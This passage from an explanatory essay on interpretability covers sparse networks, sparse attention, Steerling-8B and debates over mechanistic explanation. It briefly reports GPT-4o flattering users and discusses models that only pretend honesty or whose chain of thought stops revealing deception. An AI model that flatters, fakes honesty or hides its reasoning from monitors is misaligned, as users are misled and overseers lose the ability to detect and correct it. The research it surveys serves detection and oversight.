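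The other test used the fact that Python requires a colon after `while True` but not after `return True`. Gao and colleagues changed a channel that tracks whether the line began with a word such as `while`. The dense network became more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker than for quotation marks.

These appear to be the only published tests of bridges. They show that a readable channel can correspond to a meaningful direction in a dense network, but not that the dense network computes that direction in the same way. Researchers could find a direction for quotation marks without a sparse network, by subtracting the dense network's average activations for one type of string from its average for the other. Bridges will be worth the effort only if they also help explain how the dense network uses the opening mark to predict the closing one.

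Bridges don't avoid the large compute requirements of sparse training either, because a sparse network that matched everything a frontier model does would need to be about as capable. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training the sparse network only on a narrow range of important text, such as text where a model deceives or refuses. This would take less compute, but it would increase the risk that the sparse network learns a simpler mechanism that works only on that range, as many of Drori's pruned pronoun circuits did.

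### Making a trained model's attention sparse

Another option is to modify the dense model itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every pair of positions in every attention head. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on the query q and the key k:

probability open = 1 / (1 + e^(−q·k))

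If q·k is 5, the gate is open 99.3% of the time, and if it is −5, only 0.7%. When a gate is closed, no information passes between the two positions it connects. In ordinary attention, even very small attention weights can add up, so researchers can't ignore them.

Further training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's loss near a target. It minimises

expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − target)

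and adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is below the target, λ falls, which puts more pressure on the model to close gates. When the loss rises above the target, λ rises and the pressure eases.

Draye and colleagues did this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible connections between positions, and OLMo used 0.44%. In a text of 64 tokens, each head has 2,080 possible connections, so a head in GPT-2 uses about five on average. They report that the models kept their performance, which is only approximately true. OLMo's target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 before, so it typically gives the correct token a probability about 4% lower in relative terms.

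The modified models had smaller circuits. Draye and colleagues needed 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer when copying a string of letters. Across their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. These circuits were judged by a behavioural test, so the usual doubts about faithfulness apply.

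Sparse attention also makes it easier to explain why a model attends to a position, which attribution graphs leave out. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than forty heads in ordinary GPT-2 carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with five in the sparse version. With only five heads to check, Draye and colleagues found that features for both "opposite" and "large" determined where those heads attended. Sparsity also cut the time needed to calculate an attribution graph from hours to minutes.

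This is the most practical way to get around the cost, because it starts with an already trained model. For OLMo, Draye and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices. If developers deployed the modified model, researchers would be explaining the model people use. But the method changes only attention. The MLPs stay dense, with whatever superposition they had before, and researchers still have to work out what each connection transmits. Draye and colleagues trained OLMo on texts of only 512 tokens, so it is unclear whether such sparse attention would be enough for long documents.

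### Small networks as guides to large ones

In their main plan, Gao and colleagues hope to build a fully interpretable network about as capable as GPT-3 and collect the patterns, or motifs, that its circuits have in common. Researchers could then look for the same motifs in frontier models, so readable networks wouldn't need to compete with ordinary ones.

An explanation found in a small network can carry over to larger ones. Researchers first explained induction heads in a two-layer network without MLPs, and Barez and colleagues report that the basic principle also holds in larger models, though the mechanism there is more complex. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense networks tend to have trouble predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense networks that start from different random values. This is weaker evidence, since some tokens, such as the name of a new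 variable, are hard to predict by any method.

A catalogue of motifs could help interpretability agents as a domain-specific language helps program synthesis. An agent could check whether a group of components matches a known motif before trying to invent a new explanation. But the catalogue would include only mechanisms that the smaller network had learned. It would be least useful for the behaviours that most worry safety researchers, such as long-term planning or deception, if those depend on mechanisms that appear only in more capable models.

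### An eight-billion-parameter model with labelled concepts

Some developers have built much larger models to be interpretable by accepting a weaker form of interpretability. Anthropic's SoLU networks reached 50 billion parameters in 2022, although the improvement in readability had nearly disappeared at that size. The most prominent recent example is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6.5 × 10²² operations, or a fifth of what GPT-3 needed.

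Most of Steerling is a transformer with dense weights. Its special part, a concept module, comes between the last layer and the output. The module splits the final activations into about 33,000 concepts with labels, about 100,000 more that the model discovers during training, and a residual for everything else. To get the labels, Madsen and colleagues extracted topics from millions of documents and trained a second model to mark where they occur. The logit for each token is a sum of contributions. Here is an invented example for the word "scalpel":

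| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept: surgery | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Labelled concept: instructional tone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Discovered concept, no label | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Residual | | | 0.4 |
| Logit for "scalpel" | | | 4.5 |

Setting "surgery" to zero would lower the logit to 1.5, so an operator can reduce a concept's influence without retraining the model.

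The module makes up only 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that it causes a small loss of performance that doesn't grow with scale, and that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are all the company's own measurements, and no independent group seems to have published an evaluation.

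But Steerling labels concepts without exposing the mechanism that activates them. In the table, the sum explains why "surgery" favours "scalpel", but not how the layers below determined that the text was about surgery. For the sentence about Mary and John, a list of concepts could show what favoured "Mary" at the last step but omit the search for the repeated name. Madsen and colleagues write that they don't claim "total mechanistic transparency" and that their guarantee covers only particular questions about the output.

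The labels also deserve some caution. Guide Labs' model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the concept module accounts for over 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions. That figure includes discovered concepts, so the share from concepts that people labelled in advance must be lower. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could carry hidden information about gender, the same leakage that affects other concept bottleneck models.

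Guide Labs also advertises that the model can trace its output to the training data that "drove" it. The technical paper claims only that the system finds training passages the model represents similarly, and states that this isn't evidence of causation.

One forum user, in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*, suspected that training the model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts did not affect its decisions. This seems wrong for the final step, because the concepts feed directly into the logits. But it is a fair concern about the rest of the network, where the real decision may happen before the concepts become active.

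Guide Labs has since announced Clarity, an invitation-only platform that runs on a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*).

### Whether large models can have short explanations

Some critics think this effort has an impossible goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, in which behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. In their view, researchers shouldn't expect to understand a model by following its neurons, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules.

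Their best argument is about compression. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation of that length would be about a billion times smaller than the model. If an explanation that short were accurate, they argue, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. If it leaves out the exceptions, it will fail in unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

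Some evidence supports their point about exceptions. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that the components it leaves out may handle edge cases. Someone looking for a rare, dangerous failure might need to examine those components.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model, barely changed when researchers randomised some of its layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried different text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Their explanation held up less well when the question format changed slightly.

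These were failures of post hoc methods on ordinary networks, where advocates of design would expect them. But the argument about complexity applies to designed networks too, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This comparison is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that the resulting explanations will be short enough to use.

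A weakness of the compression argument is that an explanation of a large model could be very long and still useful, provided that its parts interact in few enough ways. Programmers can fix programs with millions of lines, which nobody can remember in full, because they can study one part at a time. Sparse weights are meant to limit the interactions between a model's parts, but so far they have only partly succeeded, since the components of the bracket circuit still have hundreds of connections to the rest of the network.

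Developers' failure to find a simpler model also doesn't show that none exists. Friedman and colleagues' networks could represent a short program for reversing strings, but training usually didn't find it, so a trained network can be much more complicated than its task requires. The critics may still be right about language, which needs far more knowledge than reversing a string.

### Judging interpretability by its uses

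Other researchers doubt that seeking complete understanding is the best use of limited time, even if it is possible. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering networks in favour of what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on current models to measure progress, and tries simple methods first, using complicated ones only if they do better.

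The team had reason to be wary. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount that DeepMind gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority earlier that year, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The autoencoders had produced many features with plausible descriptions, but DeepMind learned how little they added only by comparing them with the baseline on a real task.

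Potts, who defends the field, gives another example. When GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts says he still has no example of interpretability making a real difference to safety.

By this standard, weight-sparse networks have achieved very little, since people use them only for research. Leo Gao defended the ambitious aim at around the same time. He argued, among other things, that different internal causes can produce the same behaviour. An honest model and one that only pretends to be honest may answer every test question identically, but an explanation of the mechanism could distinguish them. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so he values knowledge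 that will outlast today's models over techniques that happen to work on them.

Gao and colleagues make a similar point about chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before answering. They find it useful for spotting deception now, but warn that it may stop being reliable. A method chosen because it works on current models could fail in the same way without anyone noticing.

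The two sides disagree mainly about how long researchers should work on a method before it has to be useful. They disagree less about individual experiments. A pragmatist could accept a sparse network that helped detect a hidden flaw better than a probe did, and Gao's team tests its explanations by predicting errors. But Gao's plan requires patience, because it depends on a network that would be thousands of times larger than the ones whose circuits people can read today.

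### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, does not require that people understand the explanation, so the limits of human memory don't apply. It wants one program to search for a formal explanation of a network's behaviour, and a second program to use that explanation to estimate, for example, how often the network will produce a catastrophic output. The explanation could be as long as the network itself.

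In its estimates, the program treats quantities as independent unless the explanation identifies a connection. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two neurons are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Without an explanation, the program estimates that both are active on 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in 10,000. If the explanation includes the fact that both neurons copy the same earlier neuron, the estimate rises to one in 100. The program can make this correction even without an example of an input that activates either neuron, which is an advantage over testing the network on examples.

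To compare explanations, the center proposes adding up surprise, measured in bits:

total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + surprise that remains after accepting it

Suppose a network answers "yes" to 1,000 questions in a row. If "yes" and "no" seemed equally likely each time, the answers would carry 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes 200 bits to state and makes each "yes" 99% likely leaves about 14 bits of surprise, for a total of about 214. An explanation that only lists the answers takes 1,000 bits to state, so it saves no bits. A program can therefore search for explanations with a low total, without a person judging whether the result looks sensible.

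This is close to the full automation that Casper wanted, but so far it exists mainly as theory and work on small networks. Nobody knows how to find such explanations for a large language model, or whether the search would take a practical amount of computation. The approach also works only for questions that can be stated precisely. A program could estimate how often a model outputs a particular command, but estimating how often the model will deceive someone would first require a formal definition of deception.

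Readable design might still help here, even though people wouldn't read the networks themselves. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs whose activity might be related. If each neuron takes only a few inputs, many pairs share no inputs, and an explanation might need to describe far fewer relationships. Researchers could test this on existing small sparse and dense networks by comparing the lengths of explanations that give equally accurate estimates.
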